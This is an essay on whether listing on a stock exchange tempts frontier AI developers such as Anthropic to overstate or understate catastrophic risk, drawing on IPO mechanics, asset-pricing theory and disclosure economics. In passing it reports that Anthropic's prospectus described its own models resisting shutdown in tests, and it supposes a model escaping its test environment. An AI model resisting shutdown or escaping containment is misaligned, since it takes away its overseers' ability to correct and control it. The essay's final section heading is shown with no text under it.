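# Would a Stock Market Listing Lead a Frontier AI Developer to Overstate or Understate Catastrophic Risk?

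## What does going public change, and what counts as misstating a risk?

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before it, founders, employees and a limited number of professional investors own the company. Afterwards, the shares trade on an exchange and almost anyone can buy them. Companies list to raise money and to give early owners a way to sell. In return, they must keep publishing their finances and the main risks they face.

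Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began going public in 2026. Leaders of several of them have said that the technology carries catastrophic risk, a chance of very large harm ranging from mass-casualty incidents to human extinction. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed in November. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started the process in June and then postponed. A listed company has to consider its share price whenever its executives talk about danger in public, and that could tempt it to make the danger sound larger or smaller than it believes it to be.

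### From private company to listed one

A private company chooses its investors. It tells them what it must to get their money, usually in confidence, and does not have to publish financial statements. An investor it deceives can sue for fraud, but outsiders rarely learn what the company said.

An American listing starts with a draft registration statement on Form S-1, which the company may send confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had done this. In a notice of a few sentences, it gave no price or number of shares and said the draft gave it the option to go public after the SEC's review. The notice was short because talk that builds demand for shares too early can count as an unlawful offer. Companies and their banks therefore keep public statements to a minimum around an offering,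 during what lawyers call the quiet period. At this stage the public can't buy shares, and the SEC's staff are the only new readers.

If the company goes ahead, it must publish the S-1 and every earlier confidential draft at least 15 days before it begins to pitch the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which investors use to decide whether to buy. Its risk factors section lists what could make the investment lose value. Public attention rose sharply, although nobody could buy shares yet. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became entangled with public markets. Press coverage focused on one sentence in roughly 90 pages of risk factors, about possible "catastrophic or existential risks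 to humanity", according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

Executives and the underwriters (the banks that place the shares with investors) then hold a roadshow, where they present the company to large funds and collect orders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that Anthropic set its price range on November 10, 15 days after the public filing, proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Much of a roadshow takes place in closed meetings, so this would be the easiest time for a company to give big investors a different emphasis from the one it gives everyone else.

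The sale can happen only once the SEC declares the registration statement effective, which it did for Anthropic on November 18. The SEC's staff press companies to disclose information, but they do not vouch for a company's view of how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Buyers do get a right to sue if the registration statement misstated or left out something material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably want to know it before deciding.

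Large funds usually take most of an IPO, but both of these offerings were also open to many other investors. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). SpaceX ran public offerings in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom alongside its American one, which no US IPO had done before, according to Davis Polk's *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026).

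Once trading starts, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares from other shareholders, and these later buyers can also sue if the company deceives the market. Analysts, plaintiffs' lawyers and short sellers now read what the company publishes. Short sellers make money when a share falls, so they have a reason to look for anything the company has played down. The company also has to publish results every quarter and review its risk factors every year, so it must regularly decide whether its old warnings still hold, while a private company can leave them unchanged indefinitely.

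Lock-up agreements stop insiders from selling most of their shares for a time after a listing. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) sets out Anthropic's schedule. The IPO covered only about 8.4% of the company's 13.4 billion shares. Directors other than the founders, along with officers and current and former staff, could sell up to 315 million more on the first day. Further batches can be sold from dates in December, January and early February. The largest early batch, 1.7 billion shares, can be sold from the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Those shares are worth about $141 billion at the offer price, so many people will care how investors react to that report.

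New shareholders have much less say over how the company is run. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, also keeps control of his company (Space Daily, *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Public investors who dislike what either company says about risk will mostly have to sell or sue, because they cannot outvote the people in control. Market pressure would therefore reach management through the share price, the courts and the value of employees' stock.

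### The listings so far

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its IPO by selling 555.6 million shares at $135. The previous record was Saudi Aramco's $29.4 billion in 2019, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). SpaceX's total rose to $85.7 billion after the underwriters used their full option to buy extra shares at the offer price, the company reported in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The shares closed 19% up on June 12, their first day of trading. By July 15, while investors waited for the company's first earnings report, the shares had slipped below the offer price, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026). They ended October at $134.72, 28 cents below the offer price, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session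 Drop* (2026) reported. SpaceX's share price is a poor gauge of what investors think about AI risk because rockets and satellites make up so much of the business.

Anthropic is a cleaner case, since AI is all it sells. It priced its shares at $83, above the proposed range, and sold 980 million of them for $81.3 billion. The underwriters again took their extra shares, bringing the offering to about $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting stock at the same price, according to the closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026), and closed at $97.17.

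The share price has swung widely since. It closed at $88.30 the next day and then dropped below $83. On November 27 it recovered to as high as $92.02, according to the German market report *Anthropic zurück über 83 Dollar* (2026). By December 3 it had reached a record, and the company was still due to join the Nasdaq 100 index, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026). When it joins, funds that track the index will have to buy the shares whatever their managers think of the company. On the morning of December 4 the shares reached $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47, the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Across 13.4 billion shares, that fall reduced the company's market value by about $130 billion.

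OpenAI filed its confidential draft on June 8, a week after Anthropic, when investors valued OpenAI at around $852 billion. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the company said at the time that it might wait, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". OpenAI remains private, and unless it revives its plan to list, it doesn't have to show the public how it described its risks in that draft.

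### Two yardsticks for a misstatement

People who accuse an AI company of exaggerating or hiding something may be comparing its statements with what the company itself believes or with what the best available evidence supports. A company can report its beliefs faithfully and still be out of line with the evidence. In the sense that matters most for a question about incentives, a company overstates a danger when it presents it as greater than the company's own evidence and beliefs support. It understates a danger when it presents it as smaller than they support, whether by omission, vagueness or false reassurance.

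Suppose a developer tests a new model to find out whether it would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The testers work in good faith and find that the model adds little to a web search, and the company tells investors so. However, the testers missed a method, already published by outside researchers, of questioning such models that draws out far more. The company believes its statement, but the statement is wrong and understates the danger relative to the best evidence available that day. If the executives had read the outside research and reassured investors anyway, they would have understated the danger relative to both that evidence and their own beliefs. In an odder case, executives privately think the model is dangerous but call it safe, and it happens to be safe, so they have misled investors with an accurate statement.

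Evidence can settle a narrow claim like this one, because someone can rerun the test. It mostly can't settle claims about the largest harms, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and informed people give wildly different odds. A company could put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 20% and find serious researchers who agree. So a charge of misstating extinction risk will usually have to show that the company didn't believe what it said, using evidence such as internal messages, board papers, or a different account given to someone else.

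A statement can also be too vague to count as a misstatement by either yardstick. In its widely covered sentence, Anthropic reported that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns and that advanced AI *could* pose such risks if safeguards were inadequate, but it gave no probability. Readers who put the odds at one in a million and readers who put them at one in three could both accept that sentence. If the people who approved it hold a definite view somewhere in between, the sentence is true, but investors still don't know what the company thinks.

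### When the message depends on the audience

On the day of the listing, the safety campaigner Max Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could end in human extinction, while "boasting to prospective investors" that the same process gave the company an edge. This criticism, among the sharpest of Anthropic, fits neither "overstates" nor "understates". DMNews presented it alongside the opposite complaint, that safety talk is marketing.

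The two messages that Tegmark describes do not contradict each other, because a process can make a company rich and also be dangerous, and an executive could sincerely believe both. The deception, if there was any, would lie in telling the public about the danger and investors about the advantage. The prospectus counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour here, since it gave investors the existential warning in writing, along with reports of models that had resisted shutdown in tests. It does not show what executives stressed in person, which notes from the meetings could establish but an accusation on social media cannot.

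A company can also talk about distant and recent harms differently. It might speak at length about extinction some years off and say little about a security failure last month, although the recent failure is the one that could bring a fine or a lawsuit this year. Counting how often a company mentions danger would not reveal this difference. The company could be overstating one harm while understating another, so the comparison has to be made separately for each harm.

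### Incentive, conduct and falsity

People arguing about AI companies and risk tend to conflate three claims: that a company stands to gain from a message, that the gain changed what it said, and that what it said was false. David Sacks, an investor who favours faster AI development, has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. Even if Anthropic does gain politically from such fears, it would not follow that the gain shaped its warnings, let alone that the warnings are wrong. People who sell fire alarms benefit from talking about fires, but fires are still a real danger. Having no financial stake does not make someone right either, since an academic who owns no shares can still badly overestimate or underestimate the danger.

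Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Ownership records, pay and lock-up dates can establish an incentive. For example, 1.7 billion shares can be sold once Anthropic has published its annual results. That is good evidence that many people will want the report to be well received, but it is not evidence that anyone will distort it.

To show that a listing changed conduct, one would want to compare statements from before and after it and find a shift that new evidence about the technology does not explain. In 2023 Amodei signed a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, more than three years before Anthropic had a share price. The desire to support a share price therefore cannot have produced that warning, although the hope of attracting private money or favourable regulation might have. His remarks when he opened trading on November 19 offer a baseline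 for the years after. He promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure.

Whether a statement about risk is false depends on the facts, not on the company's motive or a change in its tone. A company might soften its warnings after listing because its lawyers grew nervous, and the softer version might be more accurate. In early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for little more than two weeks and SpaceX for about six months. There is plenty of evidence about their incentives but, so far, very little about how listing has affected their conduct.

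## How does talk of catastrophe affect a share price?

Shareholders have a financial reason to want a company to strengthen or soften a warning only if doing so moves the share price while they can still profit. Anthropic is the easiest case to work through because its only business is AI.

### Who gains, and when

Anthropic's lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, according to MarketWatch. That is more than the 13.4 billion in existence because it includes shares Anthropic could still issue for stock options and convertible notes. Holders can sell the locked-up shares in stages over about a year. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google owns about 14% (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*).

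| Holder | When they can sell | When the price matters most to them |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Not on the first day; later in stages | The long run, since they keep control of the company |
| Current and former staff | 10% of their shares on the first day, the rest in stages | The next few months, if they plan to sell |
| Venture investors | In stages | Months to a few years, because most funds must return money to their own backers by a set date |
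| Cloud and chip partners | In stages | The long run; they also earn money by supplying Anthropic |
| Underwriters | They resell their shares at once | The offering itself, when they earn their fee |
| New shareholders | Any time | Anything from minutes to decades |
| Short sellers | Any time | Weeks or months, and they gain when the price falls |

Staff probably have the strongest interest in the price over the next few months. They can sell their shares in small batches on many dates, so most of them would gain little from the timing of a single statement. But they can sell the largest early batch just after the annual results, and later batches follow each earnings report at intervals of roughly two weeks. Insiders will therefore often decide whether to sell just after the company has updated investors on its performance.

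An owner who sells in the IPO itself has an even shorter horizon. They care a lot about how the prospectus affects the offer price but, for the shares they sell, they don't care what happens afterwards. Anthropic considered letting existing shareholders sell in its IPO, which SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras did not, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

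The founders can wait, but a high share price helps them too, because it lets the company raise money by issuing fewer shares and makes stock more attractive as pay. Amazon and Google are both shareholders and sellers of computing power, so they would lose in both roles if a government limited the training of large models.

### Why extinction barely enters a price

Extinction risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity does not survive. In theory, it has almost no effect on a share's value relative to other assets.

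Finance theory writes the price of an asset as V = E[M × Y], an average over all possible futures. Y is what the asset pays in a given future. M, the stochastic discount factor, is how much investors today value an extra dollar in that future. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that M should be zero after human extinction, because nobody is left to spend the money. If q is the probability of extinction before the payment date, the price becomes

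V = (1 − q) × E[M × Y, given survival].

The factor (1 − q) appears in both the price of a share's future payment and the price of a government bond due on the same day, so it cancels when an investor compares the two.

Suppose someone owns $1,000 of Anthropic shares and comes to believe that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone within ten years. If they sold, the $1,000 in cash would be just as worthless as the shares if everyone died. In the other 80% of futures, the shares are as good a holding as before. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) notes that extinction sets the return on both stocks and bonds to −100%. Buyers therefore weigh only the futures in which they survive.

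The only sensible financial response to a risk of extinction is to spend more now. If many people did that, they would save less, interest rates would rise and all distant profits would lose value. With a 1% chance of extinction each year, a dollar due in 20 years would be worth about 18% less today, and a dollar due in two years about 2% less. This would hurt an AI developer that expects most of its profits far in the future, but it would also hurt any other company with equally distant profits, including one that has nothing to do with AI. Shareholders can't avoid the loss by selling their shares in the developer that creates the danger, so their selling gives it little reason to be careful.

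The cancellation works only for human extinction. A disaster that killed millions would leave survivors who still preferred some assets to others. Chow and colleagues cite research by Finer, which found that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, shares fell further in American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles.

A disaster that ruins only the company is different, because its shareholders could have avoided the loss by investing elsewhere. Suppose investors learn of a 10% chance that a failure of Anthropic's models will make its shares worthless while the rest of the economy carries on. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, roughly where the shares traded on the morning of December 4, that costs shareholders about $150 billion. A 10% chance of extinction would cost them almost nothing relative to other investors.

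Some investors reason this way. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* quotes Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, as being "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update.

### A simple model of a warning

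Talk of extinction can move a share price by changing how well investors expect the company to do if extinction doesn't happen. A warning that a model is dangerous suggests that it is powerful, and customers want powerful models. But the warning could also lead to government restrictions.

Suppose a warning raises investors' estimate of the company's capability enough to add a fraction c to its value. It also adds r to the probability of restrictions, which would cost a fraction L of that value. Then

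new value = old value × (1 + c)(1 − rL).

Let c be 5% and L be 40%. If the warning makes restrictions 10 percentage points more likely, the company's value changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008, a gain of 0.8%. If it makes them 20 points more likely, the factor is 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966, a loss of 3.4%. On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is a gain of $12 billion in the first case and a loss of $51 billion in the second.

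Whether the warning raises or lowers the share price depends on these numbers, which are illustrative. The gain and the loss balance when r = c / ((1 + c)L), which is about 12% here. This break-even point falls to about 6% if restrictions would cost 80% of the company's value instead of 40%, and rises to about 24% if they would cost only 20%. Reasonable people could disagree about any given warning by more than this range.

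A warning may also make investors think the company itself is careless. If the warning adds one percentage point to the chance that shareholders lose everything, the gain of 0.8% becomes a loss of about 0.2%. The effect therefore depends heavily on what the warning is about. An essay about superintelligence in the 2030s might raise c without changing the chance of ruin, while an admission that last month's model escaped its test environment could raise both.

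The numbers probably also change as a company repeats its warnings. Investors who have heard for years that the technology is powerful learn little from hearing it again, so c should shrink. Legislators, by contrast, may act only after many warnings. A company that profited from its early warnings could therefore lose from later ones, even if all were sincere.

### What investors can infer from words and from silence

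The model takes investors' reaction to a warning as given. In practice, investors know that executives care about the share price and adjust their reaction accordingly.

Nobody can check a chief executive's claim that the chance of extinction is 5%, and the executive loses nothing simply by making it. Economists call such claims cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker knows more than the listener and has somewhat different interests, the speaker divides the possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

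A small version of their model shows why. Put the danger on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose executives want investors to believe a figure 0.1 below the truth. (They don't want investors to be far wrong, since that would cause trouble later.) If executives gave precise figures, they would understate each one slightly, and investors would stop taking them at face value. Two rough messages can still work, with "low" meaning anything below 0.7 and "high" anything above it. Investors who hear "low" assume the average, 0.35, and those who hear "high" assume 0.85. Executives who know the danger is exactly 0.7 would like investors to believe 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so they don't mind which message they send. Below 0.7 they prefer "low" and above it they prefer "high", so both messages are honest. If the gap between the truth and what executives want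 investors to believe reaches 0.25, investors learn nothing even from these rough messages.

The theory therefore predicts that companies will speak vaguely when their interests differ from their listeners'. Anthropic's statement that advanced AI could pose existential risks fits that prediction. But a cautious lawyer with no view about the share price might have written the same sentence, so its vagueness is weak evidence of bias.

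Test results are different because a company can prove them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of research that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, so their silence can reveal a lot. Imagine that every developer has a verifiable safety score from 1 (most dangerous) to 10 (safest) and wants to look safe. If none of them published their scores, investors would assume the average, 5.5, so developers with a 6 or higher would publish. Investors would then assume that the silent developers had scores between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so those with a 4 or 5 would publish too. This continues until only developers with a 1 have no reason to publish, and investors assume that any silent developer has the lowest score.

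Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this fails when investors cannot tell whether a company has the information at all. Suppose that half of the developers never ran the test and cannot prove it. Then those with scores from 1 to 4 can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Investors assume a silent developer would score about 4.6, so they take the developer with the most dangerous model for a fairly ordinary one. AI investors seem to be in a similar position, since they often can't know which dangerous-capability tests a company has run internally. This uncertainty also gives a company a reason not to run a test whose result it might have to explain.

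Silence is harder still to interpret if investors don't know whether executives would prefer to reveal or hide a frightening test result. In the model of a warning, such a result can raise the share price as long as it doesn't make restrictions much more likely. A developer might therefore publish it to show how capable its AI system is, so silence might mean only that the system was harmless and unimpressive.

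Distortion may do harm even if investors see through it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) describes a model in which managers give up good investments to make current earnings look better. Investors expect this and mark down every company's earnings accordingly, so they are right on average. But a company whose manager stopped inflating earnings would still be marked down, so managers keep giving up good investments even though this doesn't mislead investors.

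Stein wrote about earnings, but something similar could happen with statements about danger. Suppose investors assume that every company reports its danger as 10 points lower than it is. They will read an honest report of 50 as 60, so executives have a reason to report 40. Investors will then infer the right figure, but a legislator or worried member of the public who takes the report literally will underestimate the danger. This pressure is stronger when a company's leaders care more about the near-term share price. Founders who control the votes and don't plan to sell soon should feel it less than executives who could lose their jobs after a bad quarter.

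### What investors say

In September 2026, about two months before Anthropic listed, one of its researchers quit and warned that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Axios asked analysts and investors whether such talk worried them.

Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that the end of civilization did not usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on how much revenue the companies could earn, and that attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". Axios added that the danger might help sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. In the model's terms, the warning raised c.

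Paul Kedrosky, an investor, described opinion as "all over the map". Some investors feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute other shareholders. This risk is a version of the restriction term, rL.

This is useful evidence about how some professionals think, and it matches the theory well. But Axios quoted only four people, and what investors tell a reporter may differ from how they trade. The investor doubts that Dina reported on the day Anthropic listed were about growth. Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, when it had grown by 144%. With growth slowing, a claim that the next model will be far more powerful may be worth more to shareholders than it was a year earlier.

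### What prices show

Chow and colleagues argue for inferring investors' beliefs about AI from interest rates, because share prices are too ambiguous. Rapid growth would raise profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. A government might also seize the profits, or an unlisted company might earn them.

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should give a clearer signal. In the simplest model, the real interest rate equals ρ + g/σ, where ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth of consumption and σ is how willing people are to shift spending between years. If AI pushed growth to 30% a year, with ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the real interest rate would be 31%. A higher chance of extinction also raises the rate, because it works like greater impatience. Investors who expected either utopia or doom would therefore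 demand far higher rates than any seen in recent decades.

Chow and colleagues had good data on growth. On average across their regressions, real interest rates rose by about half a percentage point when forecasters expected growth to be one point higher, although changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. They had to rely on analogies for extinction. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. That supports the idea that people who expect to die sooner save less, but those savers were in a very different situation from bond traders assessing superintelligence.

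Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater chance of extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 dates when users of the forecasting site Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner. It was statistically significant within 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not within 30 days after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

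Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release cut the annual chance of extinction or utopia by about 0.1 percentage points, or almost three points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large. They also test it by comparing ordinary and inflation-protected bonds due on the same date. A change in the chance of extinction should change both prices by the same proportion, leaving their ratio the same. For longer bonds the ratio moved, so beliefs about extinction cannot fully explain the price changes.

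Several other explanations could account for the fall. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), interest rates fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this can happen if AI enriches people who own shares while those who set the price of safe bonds fall behind. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung and two co-authors suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

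The pattern may also be fragile. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models whose weights anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models, rose by about the same amount around open ones and barely changed overall. The technology is much the same in both cases, so beliefs about doom are an unlikely cause, and investors may care more about who will profit.

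Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which sells chips to several AI developers, mostly moved no more around releases of new AI models than around randomly chosen dates. This null result is probably the most relevant one for a company deciding how to talk about danger. But a release is also news about capability, so a warning that comes without a new model might have quite different effects.

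Since June 2026, investors have been able to react to safety news by trading a frontier developer's own shares. Attributing a price move to that news is difficult. SpaceX's share price also depends on its rockets and satellites, and Anthropic's shares had traded on only 11 days by December 4, falling 9% on the second. If Anthropic's shares typically move 5% a day for other reasons, researchers would need about 100 separate warnings to detect an average effect of 1%, and about nine to detect one of 3.4%.

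Other events also make the effect of talk about risk hard to measure. Insiders can sell another 303 million shares from December 15, so a fall in the price that week might be unrelated to what the company said about risk. Dina reported that Alphabet was up 4.1% and Amazon 2.4% before the market opened on the morning of Anthropic's debut. The whole market then rallied too, so it is hard to know how much of their gain came from their stakes in Anthropic.

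The best test would be to measure share prices for an hour or so after one company gives an unexpected warning on a day with little other news. If the shares of all AI developers fell, the likely reason would be fear of restrictions. If the shares of the company that gave the warning rose relative to its rivals' shares, investors had probably taken the warning as an advertisement.

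## Why might a listed AI company overstate the danger?

Critics of AI companies give four reasons why a company might benefit from exaggerating the danger. Calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, and frightened people buy protection. Warnings can also encourage strict rules, which can burden small rivals more than large companies. Finally, a company known for caution finds it easier to hire staff and win business customers. A company could benefit in all four ways even if it believed its own warnings.

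### A dangerous product sounds like a powerful one

Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and want to believe they are buying something extraordinary. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Serazio thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the people who give them intend it, and doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

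Whether a listed company gains by overstating a danger depends largely on the kind of danger. A model that could help a hacker break into a bank is probably also good at ordinary programming. A model that might disobey its operators is a worse product, however clever it is, and many extinction scenarios involve AI systems that do this. An office manager who took those scenarios seriously would not give such a model access to the office's emails. A company that only wanted to look powerful should therefore talk about hackers and say little about losing control. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that nobody should risk "losing control of the future to AI", as Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*.

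The signal also weakens as more companies use it. Suppose half of all new models are real advances, and companies issue warnings about 90% of those but only 30% of the ordinary ones. A buyer who hears a warning should put the chance of a real advance at 75%. If the makers of ordinary models notice that warnings increase sales and start issuing them 60% of the time, that chance drops to 60%. Business customers can try most models on their own work anyway, and they will learn more from that than from a warning.

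Serazio studied more than seventy of the AI industry's commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In some, AI organizes a book club or writes a child's fan letter. Marketers would presumably feature doom more often if they thought it sold subscriptions. But these commercials are for consumers, and investors may respond to something else.

### Selling the bomb and the shelter

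In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos, to a handful of organizations and warned about what it could do in cybersecurity. Sam Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, but "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman had an interest in making this accusation, because he runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, and was defending its policy of releasing models more widely.

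The scheme works only if customers buy protection from the company that warned them. A bank frightened by news of Mythos could hire an ordinary security firm or use a rival's model. Anthropic would then suffer all the political damage from the warning while its competitors took some of the extra sales. Restricting the model partly solves this problem, because only Anthropic can grant access, but it also turns away other customers who would have paid. A company might accept those lost sales out of caution, to keep the price high, or because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

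Sales data could help separate these motives. If fear creates demand, security contracts should rise more after a frightening launch than after an equally impressive one without a warning. Total revenue can't show this, because a more frightening model is usually also a better one.

In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), the writer Om Malik objects to the name Mythos, which in ancient Greek meant a story that people received rather than verified. He argues that the name invites the public to accept Anthropic's account without asking for safety tests or benchmarks, and calls the result "authority posing as confessional cosplay". A name is weak evidence, but the complaint about verification is fair when few outsiders can use a model. Still, Fortune reported on April 17 that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now campaigns about its dangers, wanted urgent international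 cooperation over Mythos's capabilities. Bengio was not selling access to Mythos, though he may have relied partly on Anthropic's own description of the model.

### Rules that hurt rivals

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He blamed the company for a wave of state legislation that he said was harming start-ups. A month later Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude, and Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being manipulated by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using dubious studies to scare the public so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

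Sacks's version depends on how the cost of compliance varies with a company's size. If every developer had to pay $50 million a year for audits, that would be 0.5% of costs for a company that spends $10 billion a year and 25% for one that spends $200 million. But if the cost were proportional to training budgets, the burden would be no heavier for small companies than for large ones. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* cites an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that safety regulation would add at most 1–2% to training costs. For the company that spends $200 million, that would be no more than $4 million.

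Legislators can also exempt small companies. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed a month before Sacks's post, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties apply to Anthropic but not to a typical start-up, so the law is poorly suited to holding back start-ups.

LeCun's version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the cost of compliance. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it or block a dangerous user, while a company that has published its model's weights cannot. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would therefore suit Anthropic and could make open models illegal. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had published some of the best-known open models.

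A company can capture regulation without inventing a danger. A 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, as summarized by Longterm Wiki, argues that safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to exploitation by powerful companies. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. They reportedly thought that no regulation could pass now, and wanted to educate members of Congress to influence what passed afterwards. A company would do this whether it sincerely expected a disaster or just wanted rules that suited it.

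Anthropic's more recent proposals are a better test of the capture argument. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. A slowdown at the frontier would fall on the largest companies and let small ones catch up, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. But Anthropic had just passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue, and a company that is ahead has something to gain if everyone slows down together. The effect would depend heavily on the details, especially whether smaller and open developers had to stop at the same level of capability.

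### The careful company

If AI is dangerous, a careful supplier is worth more. In July 2026, about six weeks after confidentially filing a draft prospectus, Anthropic aired a television commercial during a World Cup quarterfinal. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes its images of a burning house, surveillance footage and a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The cemetery appears just after a voice asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to". The commercial ends more hopefully, with the message that Anthropic is working on such questions. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire.

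The commercial is the clearest evidence that Anthropic thinks a frightening image can help its reputation. But this kind of marketing has to convince people both that AI in general is dangerous and that Anthropic can be trusted. A company that followed the incentive would overstate the danger from the industry and understate the danger from its own models. Anthropic doesn't fit that pattern neatly, because it told investors in its prospectus that its own models had resisted shutdown in tests. A fuller check would compare how often and how vividly the company describes its own models' failures with how it describes those of competitors' models.

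Business customers may not care much about extinction. A hospital choosing a model wants to know whether the model leaks patient records or makes things up. A reputation for safety helps win such customers only if they assume that a company worried about superintelligence is also careful with data, which is plausible but far from guaranteed.

The effect on hiring is probably stronger. Many of the people who can train frontier models worry about what they are building, and some would accept less money to work for an employer that shares that worry. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep talking about danger, but these researchers are also well placed to notice when a warning goes beyond the evidence.

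### What a listing adds

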